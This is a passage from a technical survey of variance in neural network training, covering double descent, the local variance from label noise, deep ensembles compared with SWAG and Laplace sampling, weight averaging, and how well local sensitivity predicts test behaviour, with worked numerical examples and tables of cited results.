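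They compared these networks with an approximate Bayesian average, obtained by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to every training step so that the weights keep moving among plausible solutions instead of settling at one. The average over eight SGLD runs had no pronounced peak. The contrast was greater when all the labels were random. The best possible prediction is then a probability of 1/10 for every class, which gives a loss of 2.303. At one width near the threshold, the SGLD average had this same loss, while single SGD networks averaged 8.659.

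Ensembles of ordinary SGD networks are a cleaner test than SGLD, which adds a prior that penalises unlikely weights as well as averaging. With 20% random labels, the classification error of ensembles of 32 or 64 networks fell steadily as width increased. With fully random labels, ensembles of 16 reduced the peak in the loss but did not remove it. This fits the prediction that an ensemble divides the interaction by the number of networks, though that formula is for squared error and Cheng and Spiegel measured cross-entropy in the random-label test. Since they never changed the data set, they also can't separate the interaction from the effect of the initialisation alone.

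*New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) adds theoretical support for the claim that a peak does not require label noise. It shows that linear random-feature models can have several descents with noiseless labels if the training data come from sources with different covariance structures. The differences between the sources determine the number and location of the interpolation thresholds.

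### The peak in local variance

A calculation around one solution can also produce a peak. In linear regression with n examples, d features and at least as many features as examples, the local variance under label noise is σ² Tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹), where X now stands for the matrix of training inputs. If these inputs are independent standard Gaussian vectors, the average of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is the identity matrix divided by d − n − 1, provided that d is greater than n + 1. The trace adds up n diagonal entries, so

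average local variance = σ² n/(d − n − 1).

For 100 training examples this gives:

| Features d | Variance divided by σ² |
|---|---|
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Below the threshold d = n, ordinary least squares gives a variance factor of d/(n − d − 1). With 100 examples, this is 1.02 for 50 features and 10 for 90. The variance therefore rises as d approaches n and falls beyond it. Adding data can also increase the variance. With 200 features, going from 100 examples to 190 raises the factor from 1.01 to 21.1.

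Arpit gives only the approximation n/d, which holds when there are many more features than examples. At d = 1,000 the approximation is 0.10, close to the exact value. At d = 110 it is 0.91, but the exact value is 11.1, so the approximation does not show the peak.

The trace equals the sum of 1/sᵢ², where the sᵢ are the singular values of X. When d is close to n, some singular values are close to zero, so fitting the label noise requires large weight changes. Adding features beyond n makes the training inputs easier to tell apart and raises the smallest singular value. With 100 examples, that value is roughly √d − √n, or about 0.5 for 110 features and 4.1 for 200.

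In a deep network, the singular values of the output Jacobian J play this role, and each direction contributes σ²Bᵢᵢ/sᵢ². Arpit argues that overparameterisation keeps the sᵢ away from zero and so reduces the effect of label noise. He relies on theorems about very wide networks, but the singular values of the image networks he tested varied enormously, so the theorems may not describe networks of practical size. His argument could still hold, since a small sᵢ does no harm if Bᵢᵢ is small too.

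Regularisation limits the peak. With Arpit's penalty λ on the weight change, each direction of the linear model contributes at most σ²/(4λ) to the variance, however small its singular value. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that a stronger penalty removes the divergence in the random-feature model.

The label-noise calculation also leaves out part of the global variance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the full error of this regression for large samples. With γ = d/n and r² the squared length of the true weight vector, it is

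r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1).

The σ² term is the large-sample form of the label-noise variance. The r² term comes from directions that the training inputs do not cover. These directions change with each new set of inputs, so the term is the sum of a squared bias, r²(1 − 1/γ)², and a sampling variance, r²(1 − 1/γ)/γ. Suppose r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25. With 100 examples and 200 features, the label-noise variance and the sampling variance are both about 0.25, so the local calculation gives only half of the global variance. With 110 features, the label-noise variance is 2.8 and the sampling variance is 0.08, so the local calculation gives nearly all of the global variance.

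### What one trained solution cannot separate

In the network with one hidden unit, adding noise of variance σ² to the training label gives the test prediction a local variance of σ²/z². This is 100σ² in the two runs that predict 10 and 0.28σ² in the other two, so local variance shows which runs are fragile.

Local variance at a test input does not show whether new hidden weights or new training data would help. In the example, an engineer who has only the network with hidden weights (1, −0.9) and training input (1, 1) has a z of 0.1, and changing either the weights or the input would raise it to 1.9. If the training input were (0.1, 0) instead, z would be 0.1 with both sets of hidden weights, so only new data would help. The local variance is the same in both situations. The engineer cannot calculate V_S, V_O and V_SO because they depend on differences between the cells of the table, and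 she has only one cell.

Separating the terms requires a crossed grid, in which a model is trained on every combination of data set and seed. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) used three independent draws of training data and eight seeds in each of three settings. The data draw accounted for roughly 16 to 22% of the variance in the two easier settings and 48% in the hardest, while the seed alone accounted for at most 10%. Much of the rest was a run-to-run residual, which would include any interaction between data and seed if each combination was trained only once. The estimate of the data's share is also very uncertain because it rests on three draws. Training each combination more than once would separate the interaction from other run-to-run noise, but would take even more compute.

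### A peak during training

*On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) reports that double descent over training time became stronger with more label noise and did not appear in the test error when all the labels were correct.

Arpit followed local variance through one such training run. He trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, after changing 30% of the training labels to wrong ones. Every five epochs he made this measurement:

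1. Take the current network and record its outputs on 10,000 training images.
2. Add Gaussian noise to these outputs and use the result as new targets.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on the targets for three epochs, with a small learning rate.
4. Repeat with new noise, five times in all, and average the squared change in the outputs.

Local variance rose until about epoch 125 and then fell. Before the peak, training accuracy climbed, while validation accuracy, measured on images outside the training set, rose and then dipped as the network began to fit the wrong labels. After the peak, training accuracy levelled off near its maximum and validation accuracy rose again. Arpit located the peak without using validation labels.

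This correlation does not show that falling local variance caused the second rise in accuracy. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule from 0.1 towards zero and had dropped to about 0.03 by epoch 125. A falling learning rate reduces the jitter of SGD and can improve validation accuracy by itself. Arpit also scaled the added noise to the average size of the network's outputs. If the outputs doubled and the network followed the noise equally closely, the measured variance would quadruple, so part of the variance curve may reflect output size.

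It is also unclear whether this is the same peak as in linear regression. In the linear approximation, fine-tuning for a time t fits a fraction 1 − exp(−sᵢ²t) of the noise in direction i. Brief fine-tuning therefore fits noise mainly in directions with large singular values, whereas the peak at the interpolation threshold comes from small ones. Arpit also did not retrain the network from scratch, so the experiment does not show whether global variance peaked near epoch 125 as well.

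In two further runs, he fine-tuned BERT-Small, a small language model, on text classification with 20% wrong labels. Local variance again peaked around when training accuracy levelled off, after roughly 22 epochs on one task and 30 on the other. This time validation accuracy plateaued instead of rising again, so a peak in local variance can occur without a second descent in test error.

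## What averaging models can and cannot remove

An ensemble over initialisations averages away variance between runs, which lowers the error at every model size, including the peak near the interpolation threshold. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the standard method, the deep ensemble, in 2017. It trains several networks independently on the same data and averages their predictions. Averaging several perturbed copies of one trained network takes much less compute, but it also removes much less of the error.

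### The gain from independent runs

Suppose K networks share the training sample S and each draws its own run randomness O. For a given S, every prediction has mean m(S) and variance Var_O(f | S). The average of the K predictions has the same mean, and its variance is Var_O(f | S)/K because the runs are independent once S is fixed. The error decomposition becomes

expected squared error = noise + squared bias + sampling variance + (optimisation variance)/K.

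In the electricity example, the sampling variance was 4 and the optimisation variance 2.5. If the squared bias is 1 and the noise 0.5, a single network has an expected squared error of 8. Averaging two networks reduces it to 6.75, five to 6 and ten to 5.75. Averaging more networks cannot reduce it below 5.5, because they all learned from the same data and share the same bias. Averaging five networks achieves 80% of the possible reduction.

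The engineer can also measure the gain on a particular forecast. For any K predictions f₁, …, f_K with average f_avg,

(y − f_avg)² = (1/K) Σ (y − f_k)² − (1/K) Σ (f_k − f_avg)².

The squared error of the average prediction equals the models' mean squared error minus the variance of their predictions, so a forecaster can calculate how much averaging reduces the error before knowing the correct answer. If two networks forecast 43 and 47 gigawatts and demand turns out to be 43, their squared errors are 0 and 16, with a mean of 8. The average forecast of 45 has a squared error of 4, which is the mean of 8 minus the variance of 4. This is lower than the networks' mean error but higher than the error of the better network, which the forecaster could not have identified in advance.

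*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on forecasting the El Niño climate cycle, gives the general rule that, by Jensen's inequality, an ensemble's loss is at most the average loss of its members whenever the loss is convex in the prediction. Squared error and cross-entropy meet this condition, but the 0-1 loss does not, so a majority vote can be wrong every time on an image that only 60% of runs misclassify.

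### Averaging around one solution

Now take one trained network and average K copies of it, each with its own small weight change δw_k of mean zero. In the tangent approximation the average prediction is

f(x; w*) + J(x) · (1/K) Σ δw_k.

The second term has variance (local variance)/K, so it vanishes as K grows and the average approaches f(x; w*), the engineer's prediction before she added noise. Averaging does not change the distance between that prediction and m(S).

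In an earlier example, two runs predicted 0.8 and 1.4 for a target of 1.0. The first run has a squared error of 0.04 and a local variance of 0.02. Averaging ten disturbed copies of it gives an expected squared error of 0.042, slightly worse than the undisturbed network's error. Averaging the two runs gives a prediction of 1.1 and a squared error of 0.01.

Local averaging can therefore help only through curvature. Some of that curvature comes from the network itself and can move the average prediction in either direction. In classifiers, curvature also comes from the softmax function, which turns the network's scores into probabilities.

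With two classes, a score difference of 4 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 0.98. Suppose weight noise raises or lowers the difference by 3, equally often. The two probabilities are then 0.999 and 0.73, and their average is 0.87. Averaging lowers the confidence without changing the predicted class. If that class is correct on 87% of such inputs, the averaged prediction is calibrated and the cross-entropy falls from 0.54 to 0.39, while accuracy stays the same.

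Temperature scaling can get this improvement with less computation. It divides all the scores by one number, the temperature, chosen on held-out data. In the example, a temperature of about 2.15 also turns 0.98 into 0.87. Local noise can be more selective, since it lowers confidence most for inputs where the scores are sensitive to the weights. Only experiments can show whether this selectivity helps much, and a fair test has to give every method its best temperature first.

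### Early comparisons

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, examined how much the networks around one solution differ. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. They also trained the most accurate design on CIFAR-100 and a larger network on ImageNet. They sampled networks around one trained solution by stepping in random directions, applying dropout masks, and drawing from a diagonal and a low-rank Gaussian, both fitted to the weights from the last part of training. The diagonal Gaussian treated every weight separately, and the low-rank Gaussian kept only a few joint directions of variation.

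They recorded each sample's accuracy and the fraction of images on which it disagreed with the original network. Less accurate networks disagree more just because they make more mistakes, so they divided each sample's disagreement by its error rate. At a given accuracy, independently trained networks disagreed with the original more than any local sample did. The gap was wider on harder tasks and with stronger networks.

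On unfamiliar inputs, independently trained networks disagreed much more than networks derived from a single run. Fort and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on photographs of house numbers and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much several sets of predicted probabilities differ. It was 0.384 for independent runs, about 0.15 for random directions and for checkpoints from a single run, 0.087 for the low-rank Gaussian and 0.034 for the diagonal Gaussian.

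Even independent runs disagreed less often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. Two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes would then disagree on about 19% of images. In a classifier, shared bias and sampling variance appear as images that are hard for every run. Fort and colleagues also found that local sampling and ensembling gave complementary gains, at least for a network with 71% accuracy.

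*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) compares local methods and deep ensembles on one scale. A method's deep ensemble equivalent is the number of independently trained networks that would match its log-likelihood on test data (minus the cross-entropy, so higher is better). Every method is evaluated at its best temperature, so one that only softens overconfident probabilities scores little better than a single network.

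One of the methods they tested was SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian, which Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019. It uses the jitter of SGD as its noise source:

1. Start from a trained solution and continue SGD with a constant learning rate.
2. Save the weights at regular intervals, for example after every pass through the data.
3. Take the mean of the saved weights as the centre of a Gaussian.
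4. Estimate C as half the diagonal matrix of the weights' separate variances plus half a low-rank covariance from the last few saves.
5. Draw many sets of weights from this Gaussian and average the predicted probabilities.

The ranges below cover the convolutional networks tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ImageNet had only one network, a ResNet-50.

| Method | Source of the samples | Equivalent on CIFAR, 100 samples | Equivalent on ImageNet, 50 samples |
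|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Curvature at one solution | 1.1 to 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Dropout | Random masks on one network | 1.1 to 1.5 | Not tested |
| SWAG | SGD jitter around one solution | 2.0 to 6.0 | Not tested |
| Snapshot ensemble | One long run with a repeatedly raised learning rate | 6.2 to 100 | 4.2 |

On ImageNet, 50 samples from the Laplace Gaussian performed no better than the single network they came from. SWAG did better, but 100 forward passes gave at most the benefit of six independent networks. Snapshot ensembles did much better on CIFAR. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), checkpoints from one run mainly capture local variance within one basin, but a snapshot ensemble raises the learning rate after each save, which can move the network to a different solution. The score of 100 came from a single combination of network and data set, and Ashukha and colleagues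 suspect that the ensemble used for comparison had not trained long enough.

Averaging worked surprisingly well even with a single trained network. Ashukha and colleagues averaged one ResNet-50's predictions over fifty random crops and flips of each ImageNet picture, which lowered the cross-entropy from 0.938 to 0.805. Averaging fifty independent networks that each saw only the central crop gave 0.788. This doesn't contradict the tangent argument, because a new crop is a large change to the input and can show the network a different part of the scene. Fifty networks with one random crop each reached 0.739, so the two kinds of averaging remove partly different errors.

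### Adding local noise to an ensemble

If local sampling improves one network, it might also improve an ensemble when added to every member. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five combinations of network and data: two sizes of image network on CIFAR-10, one on CIFAR-100, a small BERT model that classified film reviews, and a network that predicted the energies of molecules.

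The study trained each network 30 times from different initialisations. Around each solution, it built three distributions over the weights: a SWAG Gaussian, a Laplace Gaussian for the last layer only, and a version of the Laplace Gaussian made more flexible by a normalising flow (a learned, invertible transformation). It also tested the mean of the SWAG Gaussian alone, a method called SWA, which uses one set of weights per ensemble member and no sampling. The study assembled 30 random ensembles of each size, from 2 to 20 members, and the methods that sample weights used 200 samples per prediction.

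The table gives each method's average rank on log-likelihood, where 1 is best and 5 is worst.

| Method | 1 member | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain networks | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| SWA | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Laplace with flow | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Plain networks performed worst when used singly but best in ensembles of 10 or 20, while SWAG showed the reverse pattern. On CIFAR-100, SWAG lowered the cross-entropy of a single network from 1.022 to 0.960, but with 20 members the plain ensemble had 0.755 and the SWAG ensemble 0.772. The harm from adding local noise is small compared with the gain from ensembling, but it is surprising that the noise did any harm.

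Calibration may be one reason. On CIFAR-100, SWAG reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.066 to 0.020 for a single network, but increased it from 0.049 to 0.079 for an ensemble of 20. Averaging different networks already lowers confidence, and local noise lowers it further. Jordahn and colleagues tuned the noise for each network separately, and they note that calibrated members can form an underconfident ensemble.

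Averaging calibrated networks can produce underconfident predictions. Suppose two networks in a two-class problem each give their chosen class a probability of 0.8 and are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time (0.64/0.68), but their average probability is still 0.8.

Further experiments by Jordahn and colleagues support this explanation. When they shrank the covariance of the noise in CIFAR ensembles, the log-likelihood improved in almost every case. For SWAG ensembles of 5 and 10 members on CIFAR-10, an intermediate amount of noise beat both the plain ensemble and the full SWAG version, so local noise can still help when tuned for the whole ensemble. Neither drawing more weight samples nor giving the members unequal weights closed the gap. They did not fit a temperature to each finished ensemble, which might have narrowed it.

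Part of SWAG's advantage also comes from its centre, which is the SWA average of the weights. SWA ensembles, which use no sampling, had the best log-likelihood of the five methods for the smaller CIFAR-10 network and for the molecules at 20 members. On the film reviews, however, SWA did worse than plain networks, probably because the extra training steps increased overfitting.

The general result had exceptions on the film reviews and the molecules, where ensembles of networks that used dropout in both training and inference still outperformed plain ensembles, even with 20 members. Jordahn and colleagues put this down to better regularisation during training. The standard errors for large ensembles understate the uncertainty, because any two ensembles of 20 drawn from the same 30 networks share at least ten members.

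Local noise was more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Jordahn and colleagues tested how reliably each ensemble was more uncertain about inputs from another data set than about ordinary test inputs. Ensembles with local noise generally did better, but with 10 or 20 members the advantage was very small and often came with a worse log-likelihood on ordinary inputs. SWAG also needs more memory. With a covariance of rank 100, each member takes up roughly a hundred times as much as a plain network. That memory could instead hold many more independent networks.

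### What newer comparisons add

In the most recent broad comparison, *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise sleep stages from 169 day-long recordings of mice. They tested nine methods on new recordings of the same kind and on five data sets with real shifts, which came from mice with a different genotype, from other laboratories and, in one case, from rats. Methods that combine several basins did best. Averaging improved accuracy and calibration modestly on recordings of the same kind and more clearly on the shifted ones.

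Averaging did not help the networks identify the recordings on which two human scorers disagreed. This makes sense if such disagreement is mostly label noise, which is the same for every network. The methods that combine basins included both plain ensembles and SWAG ensembles, so their overall success does not show whether local noise adds any benefit.

A smaller comparison in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) is consistent with the older results. SWAG was competitive on accuracy, but a deep ensemble did better on the main predictive measures.

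The negative result of Jordahn and colleagues applies to particular approximations, and they name crude approximation as a possible cause, so better samplers may still give a different result. SWAG and Laplace assume that the plausible weights around a solution form a Gaussian, which is a crude description of a real basin. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) instead start a sampling algorithm from each of several trained solutions and let it explore without assuming a shape. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) describes ensembles of this kind as the state of the art in uncertainty estimation for Bayesian networks. Such sampling still takes considerably longer than ordinary training, even for small networks.

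### Averaging the weights instead

An ensemble of K networks needs K forward passes for every prediction. Weight averaging needs only one, because it combines the K networks into a single network by averaging their weights.

The tangent approximation shows when this works. Let w̄ be the average of the weights w₁, …, w_K, and expand each network around it:

f(x; w_k) ≈ f(x; w̄) + J(x)(w_k − w̄).

The differences w_k − w̄ sum to zero, so averaging the first-order expansions of the members' predictions around w̄ leaves f(x; w̄). To first order, the network with averaged weights predicts the average of the members' predictions. The remaining error grows with the square of the distance between the weights.

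The model f = w²x shows both cases. At x = 1, networks with weights 1 and 1.2 predict 1 and 1.44. The average of these predictions is 1.22, close to the 1.21 predicted by a network with the average weight, 1.1. Networks with weights 1 and −1 both predict 1, but a network with their average weight, 0, predicts 0.

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, turn this into a formula for the expected squared error. Leaving out label noise, it is

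squared bias + (1/K) variance + ((K − 1)/K) covariance + a locality term.

The variance is of one network's prediction, and the covariance is between two networks' predictions. The locality term is of the order of the squared distance between the weights and their average. Without this term, the formula describes an ordinary ensemble. If the networks share only their training data, their covariance equals the sampling variance, and the formula reduces to the one for independent runs.

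Weight averaging thus has two conflicting requirements. The members should make different errors, which lowers the covariance, but their weights should stay close together. Ramé and colleagues relax the second requirement to requiring only that the members lie in one basin. To achieve this, they fine-tune every member from the same pretrained network, using different data orders and augmentations and moderately different settings. When they used extreme settings, or started the members' final layers from different random weights, the averaged network could be worse than its members.

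They tested the method on DomainBed, a benchmark in which a network trains on several kinds of image, such as photographs and clip art, and is tested on a kind it has not seen. These are the average accuracies over five data sets when all members shared a trained final layer at the start:

| Method | Networks run per prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network on validation data | 1 | 65.6% |
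| Averaged weights from one run | 1 | 67.1% |
| Averaged predictions of 20 runs | 20 | 67.2% |
| Averaged weights of 20 runs | 1 | 67.6% |
| Averaged weights of 60 runs | 1 | 68.0% |

Averaging the weights of 20 runs did slightly better than averaging their predictions and took a twentieth of the compute per prediction. The first-order argument implies only that the two should be close, so it does not explain the small advantage. The 60 runs used three different splits of the data, so averaging can also reduce some of the sampling variance.

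When the averaged models all start from the same pretrained network, whatever that network contributes to their errors is common to all of them. This contribution is part of the covariance between their errors, so averaging more models does not remove it.

Ramé and colleagues also use the formula to predict when averaging will help on new kinds of data. In the lazy regime, they show that variance grows as test inputs move away from the training inputs, which leaves more for averaging to remove. If instead the relation between inputs and labels changes, the error is mostly bias. In their example, a set of coloured digits, the link between colour and label is reversed at test time. Every network had learned the wrong rule, and averaging did not help.

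### Estimating disagreement from one network

Local perturbations can sometimes indicate where an ensemble's members would disagree, but they cannot replace the ensemble's average. *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2020) looks for weight changes in a single trained network that leave the training loss almost unchanged, and estimates how much they would move a given prediction.

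1. Compute the m eigenvectors of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalues. Moving along these directions changes the training loss most.
2. Take the gradient of the prediction at the test input, J(x), and remove its components along these m directions.
3. Use the length of what remains as the score for that input.

Near a minimum, moving a distance t along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about λt²/2. Moving along the flat directions, where λ is small, therefore produces a "local ensemble" of networks that fit the training data about equally well. The squared score is proportional to the local variance when C is the same in all the flat directions and zero in the others.

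In the two-weight model f = w₁x + w₂, trained on x = 1, the only flat direction is to raise w₁ and lower w₂ by the same amount, which leaves the training prediction unchanged. The squared score is 0 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 3. Multiplying these by 0.25, the variance of the starting weights, gives exactly the variances between runs at those inputs, 0 and 0.5. A calculation at one solution gives the variance between runs here because the model is linear and training never moves the weights along the flat direction.

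The Laplace variance weights each direction by the inverse of its eigenvalue, so it becomes unstable when eigenvalues are close to zero. Madras and colleagues avoid this by giving all flat directions equal weight. The user still has to choose m. If m is too small, the score includes directions that the data constrain, and if m is too large, the score leaves out some directions that the data don't constrain. One option is to decide how much a small weight change may raise the training loss and choose m accordingly.

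To check the score, Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks with different seeds on each of four small data sets. The correlation between the score and the standard deviation of the 20 predictions was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for house prices and abalone ages, and 0.50 for diabetes. They averaged the score over all 20 networks before computing these correlations, so the score of one network, which is what a user would have, may correlate less strongly with that standard deviation.

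The method also accounts only for flat directions around the trained network's solution. In the one-weight model with solutions at +1 and −1, the loss curves upwards at both, so there is no flat direction and the score is 0 for every input, even though half of all runs predict the opposite sign. Where the score does work, it estimates how far other networks' predictions would be from this network's, but not whether they would be higher or lower. The engineer can use it to tell which forecasts to distrust, but not how to correct them.

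## What local variance says about a model's test performance

Local variance can be measured with only one trained network, so it would be a convenient guide to how that network will perform on new data. It could be informative in three ways, each of which needs separate evidence. Local variance on the training inputs might match local variance on test inputs, it might show how well the network withstands a particular disturbance, such as rounding, or it might predict the test error of the undisturbed network.

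### From training inputs to test inputs

The formulas for rounding and SGD noise used the Hessian of the training loss, which describes the network only at its training inputs. They apply to new data only if the network is about as sensitive to weight changes there as it is on the training inputs. It might not be, because the weights were fitted to the training inputs.

Arpit proves a bound on the difference under three assumptions. Training and test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. The noise is isotropic, so C = σ²I. The network is so wide that training barely changes its tangent kernel, meaning that each eigenvalue of the change, divided by the number of inputs, is at most a small ε in absolute value. With isotropic noise, local variance is σ² times the average squared length of J(x), which the proof relates to the initial weights w₀.

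1. Moving from w* to w₀ changes the average over the n training inputs by at most nε, because the trace of an n × n matrix is at most n times its largest eigenvalue in size.
2. At w₀, training has not yet favoured either set, so H_eff on the training inputs and H_eff on the test inputs approach the same matrix as both sets grow. If no eigenvalue of their difference exceeds τ in size, their traces differ by at most pτ, where p is the number of weights.
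3. Moving from w₀ back to w* changes the average over the m test inputs by at most mε.

The difference between the two local variances is therefore at most σ²[(n + m)ε + pτ].

This bound can be much larger than the local variance. Suppose a network has a million weights, the average squared length of J(x) is 1,000, and τ is 0.01. The local variance is then 1,000σ², but the pτ term alone allows a difference of 10,000σ². Making the network wider reduces ε but increases p.

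A simpler version of step 2 avoids the factor p. The squared length of J(x) is a single number for each input, so the law of large numbers applies directly to its average. If the standard deviation of the squared length is as large as its mean, the averages over 1,000 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs typically differ by about 3.5%. The assumption about the tangent kernel is harder to remove, and networks that learn features violate it.

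The theorem also doesn't cover label noise, the disturbance in most of Arpit's experiments. For label noise, the covariance C depends on the training inputs and is generally not isotropic. Experiments are needed to determine whether training and test inputs agree in that case.

### Estimating the effect of label noise

Computing the effect of label noise exactly requires solving a system of equations whose matrix is JJᵀ, the tangent kernel at w*. Arpit tried this for image networks using conjugate gradients, which improves an approximate solution step by step. He used only 2,000 to 4,000 training images and added a small multiple of the identity to stabilise the system, but the method still hadn't converged after hundreds of steps. Such methods are extremely slow here because the matrix stretches some directions millions of times more than others. Building the matrix alone would have taken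 thousands of passes through the network for each output.

He therefore uses the same brief retraining he used to track the ResNet-18 during training. He starts copies of the network at w*, trains them to fit the original network's outputs plus Gaussian noise, and averages the squared change in their predictions. The noise usually has a standard deviation of one tenth of the average absolute output, and the copies train with squared error, a small learning rate and no weight decay. One can measure the change on training or test inputs.

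Because the targets are the network's own outputs, a copy trained without noise would have nothing to learn and would stay at w*. This holds only if dropout is off and batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations, uses fixed statistics. Every copy sees the batches in the same order, so differences between copies come only from the noise. One must also check that the training error on the new targets falls. Arpit found this reduction difficult to achieve on ImageNet.

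Although this procedure involves training, it measures a local quantity because every copy starts at w* and stays close to it. In the one-weight model with solutions at +1 and −1, copies that start at +1 and fit small noise stay near +1, so the estimate doesn't reflect the runs that end at −1.

### Where the agreement holds and where it fails

Arpit compared local variance at training and test inputs in 324 synthetic configurations. The configurations combined three kinds of target function, inputs with 10, 20 or 50 dimensions, networks of different depths, and several levels of label noise and SGD noise. Runs that moved too far for the tangent approximation were discarded. With 1,000 training examples, local variance at the training inputs closely matched local variance at the test inputs, across values spanning more than five orders of magnitude. The match held whether the generalisation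 gap (test loss minus training loss) was small or large. A network can therefore be equally sensitive on both sets and still predict much worse on the test set.

The agreement held even for networks with one unit per layer, which surprised Arpit because his theorem assumes very wide networks. A possible explanation from classical statistics is that a network of width 1 with 50 inputs has only about 50 to 60 weights, which 1,000 examples determine well. In ordinary linear regression with 50 features and 1,000 examples, label noise of variance σ² gives a prediction variance of 0.050σ² at the training inputs and 0.053σ² at new ones.

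With 10 training examples, the two values no longer agreed. Tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 gave similar results. One training image was too few, ten were mostly enough to bring the values within 50% of each other, and 10,000 gave close agreement.

Arpit trained networks of increasing width on 1,000 synthetic examples. When the label noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, local variance fell with width on both training and test inputs. At 0.1, it fell on test inputs but rose towards σ², the variance of the label noise, on training inputs. Someone who measured local variance only on training inputs would have concluded that wider networks were more sensitive to label noise, when their predictions on test inputs were less sensitive.

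The limit of σ² arises because a copy that fits its noisy labels exactly changes its training predictions by exactly the added noise. If every copy does this, the training-set estimate is σ² for every network. Arpit argues that the test-set value is then also σ² if the training and test distributions match, so the two still agree, though trivially. The earlier linear regression with 100 examples contradicts this. The variance at the training inputs was σ² with either 110 or 1,000 features, but at new inputs it was 11.1σ² with 110 features and 0.11σ² with 1,000. His argument requires test inputs to depend on each direction vᵢ as strongly as the training inputs do, which fails when there are more features than examples.

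The training-set estimate becomes informative again when the network fits the training data only partially. With a penalty λ on the weight change, the network fits a fraction sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + λ) of the noise in direction i. Suppose there are two training examples and λ = 1. A network with s₁² = 8 and s₂² = 0.02 has a training-set variance of 0.40σ², while one with both equal to 8 has 0.79σ². Without the penalty, both networks have a training-set variance of σ².

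### Robustness to a named disturbance

Local variance measures robustness by definition, as long as the noise in the measurement resembles the noise the network will face. To test what happens when it does not, Arpit trained a four-layer network on synthetic data with seven strengths of weight decay and asked which version was least sensitive to label noise. Brief retraining gave almost the same ranking on the training inputs as on test inputs. Sharpness, measured as the trace of H_eff, gave nearly the opposite ranking, and the least sharp version was the most sensitive to label noise.

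Up to a constant factor, the trace of H_eff is the local variance under isotropic noise, such as rounding. The experiment therefore shows that robustness to one disturbance need not carry over to another. For example, the earlier model with B₁₁ = 4, B₂₂ = 0.01, s₁² = 8 and s₂² = 0.02 has a trace of 4.01 and a label-noise variance of σ². If another recipe gives B₁₁ = 2, B₂₂ = 0.02, s₁² = 4 and s₂² = 0.01, the trace falls to 2.02 but the label-noise variance rises to 2.5σ².

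Arpit explains his result the same way, saying that large singular values dominate sharpness while small ones dominate the effect of label noise. But he trained his copies for only 20 steps, which fits noise mainly in directions with large singular values, so this explanation may not fit his measurements. The comparison also favours brief retraining, because the test-set ranking used as the standard came from the same retrained copies. A stricter test would retrain each version on data with wrong labels and compare the resulting errors.

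Pruning gives a more practical test. Arpit scores each group of weights by how much a small proportional change to it would alter the probability the network assigns to its predicted class, then removes the groups with the lowest scores. He removed half the channels from two ImageNet networks and 90% from two smaller networks. The method did as well as or better than seven alternatives, including random removal. Its main practical advantage over a nearly identical existing method is that it doesn't need the true labels. The two methods coincide when the network classifies every training image correctly.

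*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides larger-scale evidence from language models. It studies how much a model's pretraining loss rises after its weights are fine-tuned or rounded, and calls this rise forgetting. For a weight change Δ near a minimum, the rise is about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the Hessian of the pretraining loss, so lower curvature along Δ should reduce it. The paper compares standard pretraining with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which at each step looks for a small weight change that raises the loss, then trains the model to do well with that change too.

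SAM gave a similar or slightly worse loss than standard training before the weights were fine-tuned or rounded, but much less forgetting afterwards. In models with 60 million weights, compared at the same fine-tuning loss, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.1 after SAM and 0.5 after standard training. For OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, using SAM only in a late phase of training reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 40% after rounding the weights to 4 bits.

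The best training schedule also depended on the goal. Lowering the learning rate over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but lowering it over only the last 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the least forgetting for a given fine-tuning loss. Watts and colleagues' models thus became more robust without becoming more accurate. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes the same conflict as a trade-off between depth and flatness, in which noisier training tends to find wide basins and less noisy training finds deeper regions with lower loss.

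### Low variance with high error

Arpit's error decomposition has separate terms for the undisturbed network's error and its local variance. Either can be large while the other is small, so he treats any relationship between them as an empirical question.

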